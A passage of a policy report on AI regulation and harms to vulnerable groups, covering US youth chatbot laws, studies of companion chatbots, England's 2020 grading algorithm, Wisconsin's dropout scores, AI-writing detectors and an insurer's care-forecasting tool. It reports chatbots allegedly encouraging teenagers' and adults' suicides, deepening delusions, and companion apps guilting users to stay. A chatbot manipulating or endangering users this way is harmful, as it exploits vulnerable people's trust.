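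New York's second law, S9051B, began in January 2026 as a proposal that Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed with the state's attorney general and Common Sense Media. Its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, said that legislators had to prevent deaths like Raine's, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The Assembly passed the bill unanimously. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October, she described a letter from a Californian mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long use of a chatbot (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

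Congress has moved more slowly. On 29 June 2026 the House passed a package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117. It includes parental controls for AI chatbots and leaves states free to pass stricter laws, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). In August a Senate committee unanimously approved a rival bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, according to Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). The bills differ on slow harms. The Senate bill would give online platforms a legal duty of care to prevent depression, anxiety and eating disorders in children, whereas the House bill provides for "reasonable policies" on dangers such as violence, sexual exploitation and drug sales. The chambers had not settled their differences when the committee voted, and in late October the Associated Press still described Congress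 as doing little to regulate AI.

### How long it took

| Death | Lawsuit | Law signed | Time from death | Time from lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setzer, February 2024 | October 2024 | SB 243, October 2025 | 19½ months | 12 months |
| Raine, April 2025 | August 2025 | Adam's Law, September 2026 | 17 months | 12½ months |
| Raine, April 2025 | August 2025 | New York's S9051B, October 2026 | 18½ months | 14 months |

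The legislative calendar partly explains these short times. SB 243 took about eight and a half months from proposal to signature, which is normal in California, where the governor has to sign or veto most of a year's bills by mid-October. The speed with which legislators proposed a bill after the first lawsuit is more notable, as is the number of states that acted in one year.

The lawsuits seem to have influenced policy more than the deaths themselves. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died in November 2023 after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots, three months before Setzer. Her family did not sue until September 2025. Her death was as tragic as his, but it had no effect on policy for nearly two years because hardly anyone outside her family had connected it with a chatbot.

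The time to signature also excludes the wait before the rules apply. Most of Adam's Law takes effect in July 2027. The first outside audits are due by January 2029, almost five years after Setzer died, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032.

### What researchers know about slower harms

Companion chatbots may harm users gradually by making them dependent, replacing human company or teaching them to expect friends who never disagree. There is much less evidence for this than one would expect from the number of laws, and some of the evidence suggests the opposite.

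Several studies have found that AI companions relieve loneliness, at least briefly. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking with another person, and more than watching videos did. In their week-long study, people felt less lonely after each day's conversation. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% said it had stopped them from attempting suicide. These were volunteers describing their own past, so the true figure could be much lower. But if Replika saved even a few of those 30 students, their survival is as hard to notice as any diffuse harm, because nobody files a lawsuit over a death that was prevented.

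The best-known attempt to measure dependence is the four-week trial by Cathy Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, in which heavy users fared worse but the assigned type of chatbot made little difference. It assigned 981 people at random to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive one, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations, which made nine groups. The similar results across groups don't show that chatbots are harmless, for three reasons. Everybody in the trial used one, so it compared kinds of chatbot and could not compare using one with going without. Participants averaged only about five minutes a day, while the California analysis quotes a figure of around two hours for Character.AI users, from a website of business statistics. And with roughly 330 people per type of chatbot, the trial could reliably detect only differences above a certain size:

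smallest detectable difference ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 ÷ 330) ≈ 0.22 standard deviations

Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would lower this somewhat. A trial of this size would probably still fail to detect a shift of 0.1 standard deviations. No user would notice a shift that small, but it could matter a great deal across hundreds of millions of people.

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published larger trials in December 2025, with 3,532 participants in all. They altered a model's internal workings to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. After a month, people showed signs of wanting to continue but were no better off psychologically. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes companions will cure loneliness, but it doesn't show that companions cause harm. Few randomised trials have run longer than a month, so a harm that takes a year to develop would not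 show up in any of them.

There is firmer evidence about chatbots that try to keep users from leaving. De Freitas and two colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps and found that the chatbot did this in more than a third of them, for instance by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. People stayed mostly out of curiosity or annoyance, and the more blatant tactics made them more likely to say they would quit the app. The experiments show that the tactic works in the short term, but not whether it does lasting damage. The participants were also adults, whereas the new rules against the tactic protect children.

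### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It gave the same percentage for signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time:

suicidal planning or intent: 800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

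emotional attachment: 800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

psychosis or mania: 800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people a week

Some people will be in more than one group, so adding the figures together would count them more than once. The figures are also uncertain because the conversations are so rare. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand, 800,000 of the 1.2 million people in the first group would not belong there.

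Above all, the numbers include people who would have been in distress without ChatGPT. In 2023 about 1.4% of American adults told a federal survey that they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If each of them had been planning for a single week, the share in any given week would be 1.4% ÷ 52, or about 0.03%. If the planning lasted five or six weeks on average, the share would be about 0.15%, which is OpenAI's figure. The comparison is rough, since ChatGPT's users live all over the world and not everyone confides in a chatbot, but it shows that the figure could be 1.2 million people a week even if ChatGPT made nobody suicidal.

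It is also compatible with serious harm. If ChatGPT were responsible for one in a hundred of those cases, that would be 12,000 people in a week. To find out how many cases it is responsible for, someone would need to compare similar people with and without the chatbot, or with two versions of it, and only OpenAI can easily do this at the necessary scale. The figure for emotional attachment is even harder to interpret, because a lonely person who becomes attached to ChatGPT may be better or worse off for it.

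### The duties one by one

| Duty | Whom it protects | Harm it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis protocol | All users, in all twelve states | Dramatic |
| Telling users they are talking to AI | All users, with stricter rules for minors in several states | Mostly diffuse |
| Age checks | Minors | Neither directly |
| Limits on session length | Minors, in California | Diffuse |
| Limits on memory, flattery and emotional reliance | Minors, in California and New York | Mostly diffuse |
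| Risk assessments and audits | Minors, in California | Both |

A crisis protocol is a procedure for recognising talk of suicide or self-harm and directing the user to help. Companies usually must have one to offer a chatbot in the state. A referral alone may achieve little; by OpenAI's account, ChatGPT told Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Adam's Law therefore requires more when a company decides that a child is in credible and imminent danger. The company must either alert a linked parent, unless that would put the child at risk, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Oregon requires companies to use clinical expertise to decide how to respond when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral.

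Disclosure is the other duty common to all twelve laws, although California requires it for adults only where a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. It could help somebody like the Belgian man, who reportedly came to believe that Eliza was real. It is less likely to prevent dependence, because research that the Assembly committee quotes suggests that many users become attached even though they know they are talking to software.

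The other protections for minors depend on age checks, which do nothing for a child's wellbeing by themselves. Under SB 243, a company had extra duties only if it knew a user was a minor, which gave it a reason not to find out. Adam's Law makes companies either determine every user's age or treat everyone as a child. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that phones and app stores will pass on an age bracket that someone enters when setting up the device. On websites, companies will probably have to use something like facial age estimation or an identity document. This also burdens adults, who may have to hand over personal information before they can talk to a chatbot about their troubles.

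The time limits are the clearest attempt to deal with a diffuse harm. By default, a child in California will be able to chat for one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change this. The daily limit covers all of one company's companion chatbots, but a child who reaches it can switch to another company's. The case for the limit is based on a correlation between heavy use and loneliness, which may not be causal. Two hours a day is still a long time for a child to spend with an artificial friend. Nobody has measured how much use is safe, so legislators seem to have picked a plausible number.

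Both new laws also restrict how chatbots can form bonds with children. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a copy of the Californian act on a legislative tracking site, bans simulated romance, excessive flattery, discouraging breaks and encouraging children to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features, including flattery, implied personal relationships and unprompted questions about a child's feelings. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst, told the Associated Press that several of the categories are vague (ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026)). It is unclear whether a chatbot would break the rule by asking "are you all right?" when a child seems upset.

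Limiting what a chatbot remembers about a child could reduce dependence but make a crisis harder to recognise. California and New York both restrict memory because a chatbot that remembers a child's secrets can build a stronger attachment. But remembering that a child mentioned self-harm yesterday can also help it respond better to an ambiguous message today. California makes an exception for information needed to keep the child safe. New York has no such exception, and forbids a chatbot to use anything a child has told it about their health or personal life more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.

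California's enforcement provisions avoid some of the difficulty of proving a slow harm. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation without having to prove that the child was injured. A company whose chatbot used banned flattery on 10,000 children could in principle owe $50 million. Families who sue for themselves must show actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress, so a child who has become slightly lonelier over two years would probably have no case.

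The act is weakest at finding out whether slow harms exist. The June 2026 version required risk assessments to consider data from actual use, and it would have let qualified researchers study anonymised results from yearly audits. The final act dropped both provisions and requires audits only every two years. Companies must publish a short summary of each audit, but the full report is not public. Auditors will check whether a company followed the rules on flattery and session length, but they don't have to check whether the children who used its chatbot were less lonely or dependent as a result.

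### Did the deaths carry other rules into law?

Raine's death led to a law that limits flattery, notifications and hours of use, and these rules will affect far more children than will ever discuss suicide with a chatbot. If dramatic cases regularly lead to rules on diffuse harm, legislators who respond to them may end up addressing both kinds of harm.

The history of SB 243 gives this reading some support. Legislators considered limiting engagement before the Raines sued, but dropped the idea. A year later, stronger limits passed in a bill named after Adam Raine, with no votes against them in the Senate. This looks like one of Kingdon's policy windows, but other developments also helped. California and New York had already passed laws against addictive social media feeds, 42 attorneys general had written to AI companies about flattery and delusions, and OpenAI had publicly backed a ballot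 measure. It is hard to say how much of Adam's Law would have passed without his case.

The rules that succeeded also fit the story of his death. His parents accused ChatGPT of isolating him from his family, and a ban on encouraging emotional reliance follows naturally from that accusation. Collecting data on how other children fare had no such link to his death, and that part was dropped. The treatment of educational tools was similarly selective. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State, a business lobby, objected that an early draft would have covered tutoring and homework tools, which it said caused none of the harm the bill was meant to address. The final version exempts research and technical tools that cannot discuss anything else. A death seems able to lead lawmakers to regulate a diffuse harm if that harm looks like an earlier stage of the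 same tragedy.

### Lonely and ill adults

These laws protect adults much less than minors. In California, adults had few protections under SB 243, and they keep them under Adam's Law, namely the crisis protocol and the conditional disclosure. A few states do more for adults. New York's 2025 law requires companies to remind users of all ages at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human, and Washington requires companies to stop chatbots from claiming to be human to anyone.

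Adults have died too, so drama cannot explain the difference. The Assembly committee's list of cases includes a 23-year-old in Texas whom ChatGPT allegedly encouraged in the hours before his suicide. A Californian with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Thongbue Wongbandue, a cognitively impaired 76-year-old, died after setting out to meet a Meta chatbot. Each of these cases has a named victim and a record of what the chatbot wrote, but none has produced anything like Adam's Law.

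One reason is the widely accepted principle that the state may stop a 14-year-old from having an artificial girlfriend but should leave a 40-year-old alone. Some adults also value these relationships, and abrupt restrictions can hurt them. When Luka removed erotic conversation from Replika in 2023, many users reacted as though they had lost a partner. But an adult having a psychotic episode may be no better able than a child to judge what a chatbot tells them, and age is a poor way to identify such people. Companies would have to recognize them from their conversations, which means monitoring every user's mental health.

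Some adults may gain protection by accident. In California, a company that doesn't check ages has to give every user the limits designed for children. In New York, a company may offer the prohibited features only to people it has confirmed are adults. An isolated widower who ignores the request to prove his age would then get a chatbot that doesn't flatter him or pretend to be his friend, though he may well miss those features.

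## Education technology: one reversed grading algorithm and many quiet systems

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of Covid-19. In England these included A-levels, which pupils take at about 18 and which decide most university places. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would have got and to rank the pupils in each subject. For most classes, Ofqual's formula used the rankings but not the estimates. According to Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020), the estimates were too generous, and more so in some schools than in others. They would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% to 13.9% in a single year.

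### How the formula set grades

Ofqual first predicted what percentage of a school's pupils would reach each grade or better in each subject. The calculation in Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) simplifies to

predicted percentage = c + r × (q − p)

Here c is the percentage of the school's recent pupils who reached the grade, q is the percentage of this year's pupils expected to reach it given their earlier exam results, and p is the same expected percentage for the recent pupils. The variable r is the share of pupils whose earlier results Ofqual could trace.

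Ofqual's worked example is a class of 35 at a school where 6.7% of recent pupils had got an A*. This year's class had done slightly better in earlier exams, so the prediction rose:

6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2) ≈ 7.9%

The formula predicted that 7.9% of the class of 35 would get an A*, so the three pupils whom the teacher had ranked highest got one. The next five got an A, and so on down the list. The formula also predicted that 3.1% would fail, so the pupil ranked last failed, whatever grade the teacher had estimated. A later step moved some borderline pupils up or down to keep national results in line.

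This worked badly for an outstanding pupil at a school with weak past results. If nobody there had recently got an A*, c was zero, and in a large class that pupil's earlier results hardly changed the average. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a paper on algorithmic bias named after a chant at the pupils' protests, accepts that Ofqual could reasonably correct for generous teachers school by school. It objects to making each class's grades follow the school's record so closely, when a grade is supposed to reflect what one person can do.

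Pupils in small classes had an advantage. Statistics on a handful of pupils are unreliable, so Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' estimates in subjects where a school had fewer than about 15 pupils. Private schools have many classes of that size. The share of their grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points from the previous year, compared with 2.0 points at comprehensive schools and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges.

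### Four days in August

Pupils received their grades on 13 August. Of 718,276 A-level grades, 39.1% (about 281,000) were lower than the teacher's estimate, mostly by one grade, and 2.2% were higher. Pupils protested, and newspapers ran many stories about lost university places. On 17 August ministers gave way and let pupils have their teachers' grades, or keep the calculated grade if it was higher. The UK government's *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades* cited "inconsistent and unfair outcomes". Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland abandoned similar formulas the same month.

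Officials had known about the main problems. In a written statement to MPs, Ofqual (2020) said it had expected trouble for bright pupils at low-attaining schools, estimated that this affected about 0.2% of grades, and counted on appeals to correct them. It also briefed the prime minister's office on the risks on 7 August, according to FE Week's *Ofqual and the exams fiasco*. Public opinion had also seemed favourable, as 89% of respondents to Ofqual's consultation agreed with its aims for standardising grades. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, concluded that people can easily believe a policy is fair overall but change their minds once it affects them individually.

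The harm was easy to see because it reached everyone on the same morning, so a reporter could find dozens of aggrieved pupils within hours. Pupils could also point to a specific loss by comparing the official grade with their teacher's estimate, a comparison that an ordinary exam doesn't offer. In the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), Taylor described 1,000 pupils who each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would miss it on the day. In 2020 a formula had to select those 200, and each could correctly say that they would probably have got the A.

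The size of the harm is much less clear. The Office for Statistics Regulation's review *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) found that the gaps between richer and poorer pupils had not widened, but that a widespread belief that they had was a key cause of the anger. There were some grounds for that belief. MPs heard that, compared with teachers' estimates, the formula had cut the share of grades at C or above by 10.4 percentage points for poorer pupils and 8.3 points for richer ones. But at A and A*, richer pupils lost more, according to Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020).

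The reversal also did harm, though hardly anyone noticed. Teachers had put 37.7% of grades at A or above, compared with 27.6% under the formula. Pupils with strict teachers gained little from the change and had to compete for university places with pupils whose teachers had been generous. Nobody could identify the pupils who lost out this way or protested on their behalf. Ministers had replaced a visible harm with a diffuse one that may have been no smaller.

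They could act quickly partly because the teachers' grades were already on file. Few harmful systems have a ready replacement, so the four-day reversal was due as much to how easy the remedy was as to how salient the harm was. The affair did not lead to a new law on grading by algorithm.

### A decade of dropout scores

In 2012 Wisconsin's education department began scoring middle school pupils on how likely they were to finish high school on time. Its Dropout Early Warning System used more than 40 pieces of information about each pupil, including test scores, absences, family income and race. Pupils who scored clearly below 78.5% were labeled high-risk, which was meant to bring them extra help.

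About 11% of pupils, or some 7,000 in each year group, got the label. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that just under 70% of labelled pupils graduated on time anyway. So the warning did not come true for almost 5,000 pupils in each year group, although some of them may have graduated because they got help as a result of the warning.

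In April 2023 Todd Feathers reported in The Markup, an American news site, that the department had known about racial disparities since 2021. In its own analysis, the false-alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils, and 18 points higher for Hispanic pupils, than for white pupils. Some pupils told The Markup they found the label stigmatising.

Perdomo and colleagues found what looks like the opposite bias. Among pupils who in fact had an 80% chance of graduating, the system gave white pupils scores of around 35% and non-white pupils around 60%, so a school that started with the lowest scores would have helped the white pupils first. The two findings are compatible if the state's rate measures how many of the pupils who graduated had carried the label. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 pupils in group A, but only 50 of the 1,000 in group B, have a 60% chance of graduating. Everyone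 else has a 95% chance, and the system labels exactly the pupils at 60%. A label is then a false alarm 60% of the time in both groups, but among the pupils who graduate:

labelled in group A: 300 ÷ (300 + 475) ≈ 39%

labelled in group B: 30 ÷ (30 + 903) ≈ 3%

Among pupils who will graduate, a system can wrongly label a much larger share of Black pupils than white pupils as at risk. The same system can still give white pupils priority for help over equally vulnerable Black pupils. No pupil could have discovered either fault from their own score.

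To test whether the label helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just below the high-risk line with pupils just above it, who should have been much alike in other ways. The label was associated with a 5-percentage-point rise in on-time graduation, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, so the label may have had no effect. Five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts, and the researchers calculated that the state could have aimed its help just as well by choosing schools instead of individual pupils.

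If the label had no effect, that may be because schools did little with it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state did not systematically record what help, if any, schools gave in response to the scores. The label's effect also matters legally. García Mathewson (2023) explains in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* that an American public body needs a compelling purpose to treat people differently by race. Preventing dropouts might qualify, but only if the system prevented them.

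The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023, six months after the article. In its letter to school districts, the department said it wanted to explore tools to meet the current needs of staff and pupils, and did not mention race. In 2026 it was still evaluating the system's future, according to its *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*. A journalist's reporting on an internal document probably led to the withdrawal, since the department had kept the scores running for two years after its own analysis.

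### Essays flagged as AI-written

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many schools and universities began using software meant to detect AI-written text. Early detectors relied heavily on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a language model predicts each next word. If the model gives the words in the text a geometric average probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Both AI-written text and writing by people with a limited English vocabulary tend to have low perplexity.

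In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors of AI-written text on 91 essays written by people for TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors classed 61% of the essays as AI-written, but they made very few mistakes on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the rate fell to about 12%.

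The sample was small, and later studies report better results for newer tools. In 2024, Yang Jiang and colleagues at ETS, which runs TOEFL, trained detectors on essays from a graduate admissions test and found almost perfect accuracy, with no bias against non-native speakers. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas at the University of Chicago compared four detectors. The best commercial one wrongly flagged almost no human writing, while a free, open-source one made far too many errors for use in disciplinary cases. The 61% figure therefore fairly describes several tools from 2023, but not detectors in general. It is hard to know how many teachers still use the inaccurate ones.

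Even a good detector can do a lot of harm. When Vanderbilt University switched off a detector made by the company Turnitin in August 2023, it pointed out that the claimed error rate of 1% would have meant about 750 false flags among the 75,000 papers it had submitted the year before. If the errors fell at random, a student who handed in 40 essays during a degree would have a one in three chance of at least one false flag:

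1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

False flags from AI-writing detectors probably don't fall on students at random. People tend to keep the same writing style, so a detector may flag a few students repeatedly and most students never. A student who protests is in a weak position, because one who had cheated would say the same thing. Universities also handle these cases in private, which makes it hard for wrongly accused students to find one another.

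### Software that monitors pupils

Many American schools scan what pupils write on school accounts for signs of self-harm or violence. Schools usually buy the software to prevent suicides and shootings, so fear of dramatic harm helps explain its use. The harms from the scanning itself are mostly diffuse. Staff read private writing that turns out to be innocent, and pupils may become less willing to write honestly or look for help online.

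In Lawrence, Kansas, the monitoring company Gaggle raised nearly 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be of no concern, the Associated Press reported in 2025. More than 200 of the alerts were false alarms over homework. Officials took around 400 seriously. A 2023 review by RAND, an American policy institute, found very little evidence on whether such software prevents suicides, though many parents would accept the needless alerts if even one of the others stopped a suicide.

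False alarms occasionally make the news. In October 2025, armed police near Baltimore handcuffed a 16-year-old outside his school after camera software mistook a crisp packet for a gun, and newspapers around the world reported it. They don't report it when software wrongly flags a pupil's short story to a deputy head, although this must happen far more often.

### Chatbots and learning loss

Pupils may learn less if a chatbot does their thinking for them. The best-known test is a randomised trial that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and pupils practised problems on it and then sat a short exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with only their books and notes, with a standard chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a tutor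 version of that chatbot. They gave the tutor version the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, and instructed it to give hints rather than answers.

| Compared with books and notes alone | Practice score | Unaided exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | About the same |

The tutor version removed nearly all of the loss but produced no clear gain. Pupils with the standard chatbot often just asked it for the answer. The chatbot solved the practice problems correctly only about half the time, so its wrong answers may have caused some of the loss. Current models rarely get school mathematics wrong, which removes that problem but makes copying more rewarding.

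A smaller trial in January 2026 had a similar result with adults. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, of the AI company Anthropic, asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar coding library. Those who had an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Participants who used the assistant mainly to ask for explanations did well.

Other trials have found gains. Greg Kestin and colleagues at Harvard reported in 2025 that physics students learned about twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from an active-learning class, and in less time. A World Bank trial in Nigeria found that six weeks of after-school sessions with a chatbot and a teacher raised scores by about 0.3 standard deviations. The comparison group had no extra sessions, so some of the gain may have come from the additional teaching time. Ruiqi Deng and colleagues pooled 69 experiments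 and found large average benefits, but warned that some studies may have measured what students could do with ChatGPT's help, not what they had learned. The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* reports that general chatbots can improve pupils' work without improving their learning, and that tools designed for teaching do better.

The harm depends on the product and on how pupils use it, and nobody knows how large it is over several years. It would also be unusually hard to notice. In the Turkish trial, the pupils who learned less did not realise it. Their practice scores had gone up, and good homework usually reassures parents and teachers. National test results would not settle the matter either, because the scores of weaker American pupils began to fall about ten years before ChatGPT, and a further fall could have several causes.

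### What the law covers

The EU's AI Act treats four uses in education as high-risk: deciding who gets into a school or course, evaluating what pupils have learned, deciding what level of education someone should receive, and watching for cheating during tests. According to its preamble, these systems can shape the course of a person's education and working life, and can repeat old patterns of discrimination. Providers will have to manage the risks, check their data for bias and allow for human oversight, but the EU has postponed these duties until December 2027. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned systems that infer emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons.

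The A-level affair may have helped to put education on the EU's list of high-risk fields. The European Commission's white paper of February 2020 gave health care, transport, energy and parts of the public sector as examples of such fields, but did not single out education. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 added it. The English scandal and a similar dispute over the International Baccalaureate, a diploma that pupils take in many European countries, both happened between the two documents. The dates alone don't show that either dispute influenced the Commission, which added several other fields at the same time.

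The Act also covers some of these systems much better than others.

| System | Would the EU's high-risk duties or ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Algorithm that sets exam grades | Yes, though a fixed formula like Ofqual's might not count as AI |
| Dropout predictor | Probably, if schools use it to decide what teaching a pupil gets |
| AI-writing detector | Yes during tests, unclear for homework |
| Scanning of pupils' messages | Probably not, as the Commission limits the emotion ban to biometric data such as faces and voices |
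| General chatbot that does homework | No |

US federal rules protect pupils' data more than their grades or learning. The Federal Trade Commission revised its children's privacy rule in 2025 and gave most companies until April 2026 to comply. Companies now need separate parental consent before sharing the data of a child under 13 with most other companies, and they may not keep it indefinitely. The FTC left out provisions it had proposed specifically for school software. The rule does not require risk scores to be accurate or chatbots to help pupils learn.

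State measures have been narrow or undemanding. Ohio required every school district to adopt a policy on AI by July 2026, but left most of the content to the districts. In 2025 Nevada barred public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of counsellors and psychologists, and Illinois barred community colleges from using it as the sole instructor of a course. New York banned facial recognition in schools in 2023, after parents in Lockport sued over a local system. The chatbot laws that followed the deaths of teenagers are much stricter, but they cover attachment and self-harm rather than homework.

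Education therefore only partly supports the claim about salience. A visible harm ended England's formula in four days, while Wisconsin's scores lasted eleven years, and drama and ease of proof explain more of that difference than the size of the harm does. But European legislators put exam marking and admissions on their list, and American states passed several modest rules, although nobody had died. All of these rules cover an identifiable decision or practice that an official can inspect. People have also long argued about unfair marking, so legislators could imagine what a biased algorithm would do. Learning loss from a chatbot involves no official decision and has no such history, and when a pupil's homework has improved, nobody has a reason to investigate.

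## Elder care: denied treatment, monitoring and fraud

When an insurer stops paying for an older patient's care, it makes a decision about a named person on a specific date. The harm to a pupil who learns less because of a chatbot cannot be dated this way. Yet even a specific decision can be hard to challenge. American patients have spent three years in court without a ruling on whether an algorithm cut off their care.

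### How nH Predict estimates a stay

The dispute concerns Medicare Advantage, in which the US government pays private insurers to cover people who would otherwise be in its own Medicare programme. Insurers receive a set payment per member, so they gain by refusing care whether or not the patient needs it. Post-acute care, which is nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay, is an obvious place to save. Medicare's average payment for a stay in a skilled nursing facility was $16,000 in 2023, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research group KFF.

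nH Predict is a forecasting tool from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. It compares a new patient with a database of about six million others, as Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, explains. Potter is a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry. The tool estimates how much function the patient will regain, how much help they will need at home, how likely they are to return to hospital and how many days they will stay.

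UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that the nH Predict tool makes no decisions. Care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, use its forecast to plan the patient's discharge and to help them choose when to review the case. A coordinator can extend the stay, but only a physician can end coverage. The physician must apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient and, the company says, does not rely on nH Predict.

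Even on this account, the forecast could affect who loses coverage, because it influences when someone reviews whether the patient still needs to be there. *Refusal of Recovery* (U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2024) describes a patient whose stay was forecast to last 16.6 days, based on similar patients. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth refused further coverage on day 17. If 16.6 days was close to the median, about half of the similar patients had stayed longer. The timing in one case could be a coincidence, but Potter also cites press reports that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast, with discipline for staff who missed it. For a single stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours, though staff would have more room if the target applied to an average across many patients.

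### The lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action, filed in November 2023, which alleges that the company used an algorithm called nH Predict in place of doctors.

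News stories often repeat that the tool has a "90% error rate". The figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals but that only about 0.2% ever appealed. On those numbers, 1,000 denials would lead to two appeals, and the results of two appeals are very weak evidence about whether the other 998 denials were wrong.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides the state laws behind them. Two contract claims survived. UnitedHealth promised in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about care, so the court can consider whether the company kept that promise. It will not decide whether Lokken needed more rehabilitation. A March *Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota requires UnitedHealth to disclose how nH Predict works, what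 savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care. The company does not have to disclose the source code or underlying data.

Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for asking the court to certify the class and December 2027 as the date to be ready for trial. Both dates may move later, because in September she let UnitedHealth add a new defence and told the parties to propose later deadlines (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). The defence, which UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) calls the filed rate doctrine, generally bars lawsuits that challenge prices a regulator has approved.

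Delay matters more to these plaintiffs than to most. Carol Clemens and William Hull were suing in their own names in February 2026, but by August their estates had replaced them as plaintiffs.

### Denial rates and appeals

The Senate inquiry, by the subcommittee's Democratic majority staff, obtained figures that insurers did not have to publish.

| UnitedHealthcare's denials of prior authorization | 2019 | 2022 |
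|---|---|---|
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All post-acute care | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |

Prior authorization means the insurer's permission before treatment starts. Regulators could see only the first row, which shows almost no change. Post-acute requests are a small share of the total, so a ninefold rise in refusals of nursing care hardly moved the average.

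It is much less clear that nH Predict caused the rise. The rise was in refusals to admit patients, whereas the lawsuit is about cutting stays short, and UnitedHealth told the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the algorithm made no admission decisions. The timing also fits poorly. The subcommittee treats 2022 as naviHealth's first full year of managing these patients, but UnitedHealth said in a court filing that naviHealth began some of the work in July 2019, when refusals were still rare. Other technology may have contributed. According to minutes from 2021, tests of a different automated system produced faster reviews and more denials, which the company attributed to reviewers finding evidence they had previously missed. The subcommittee calls the figures troubling whether software or people were responsible.

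The best data on appeals come from HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a study by the health department's inspector general. It examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024 at 19 insurers, which cover about 86% of Medicare Advantage members according to PALTmed (2026), an association of clinicians in long-term care. For every 1,000 requests, its percentages imply:

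refused: 1,000 × 0.12 = 120

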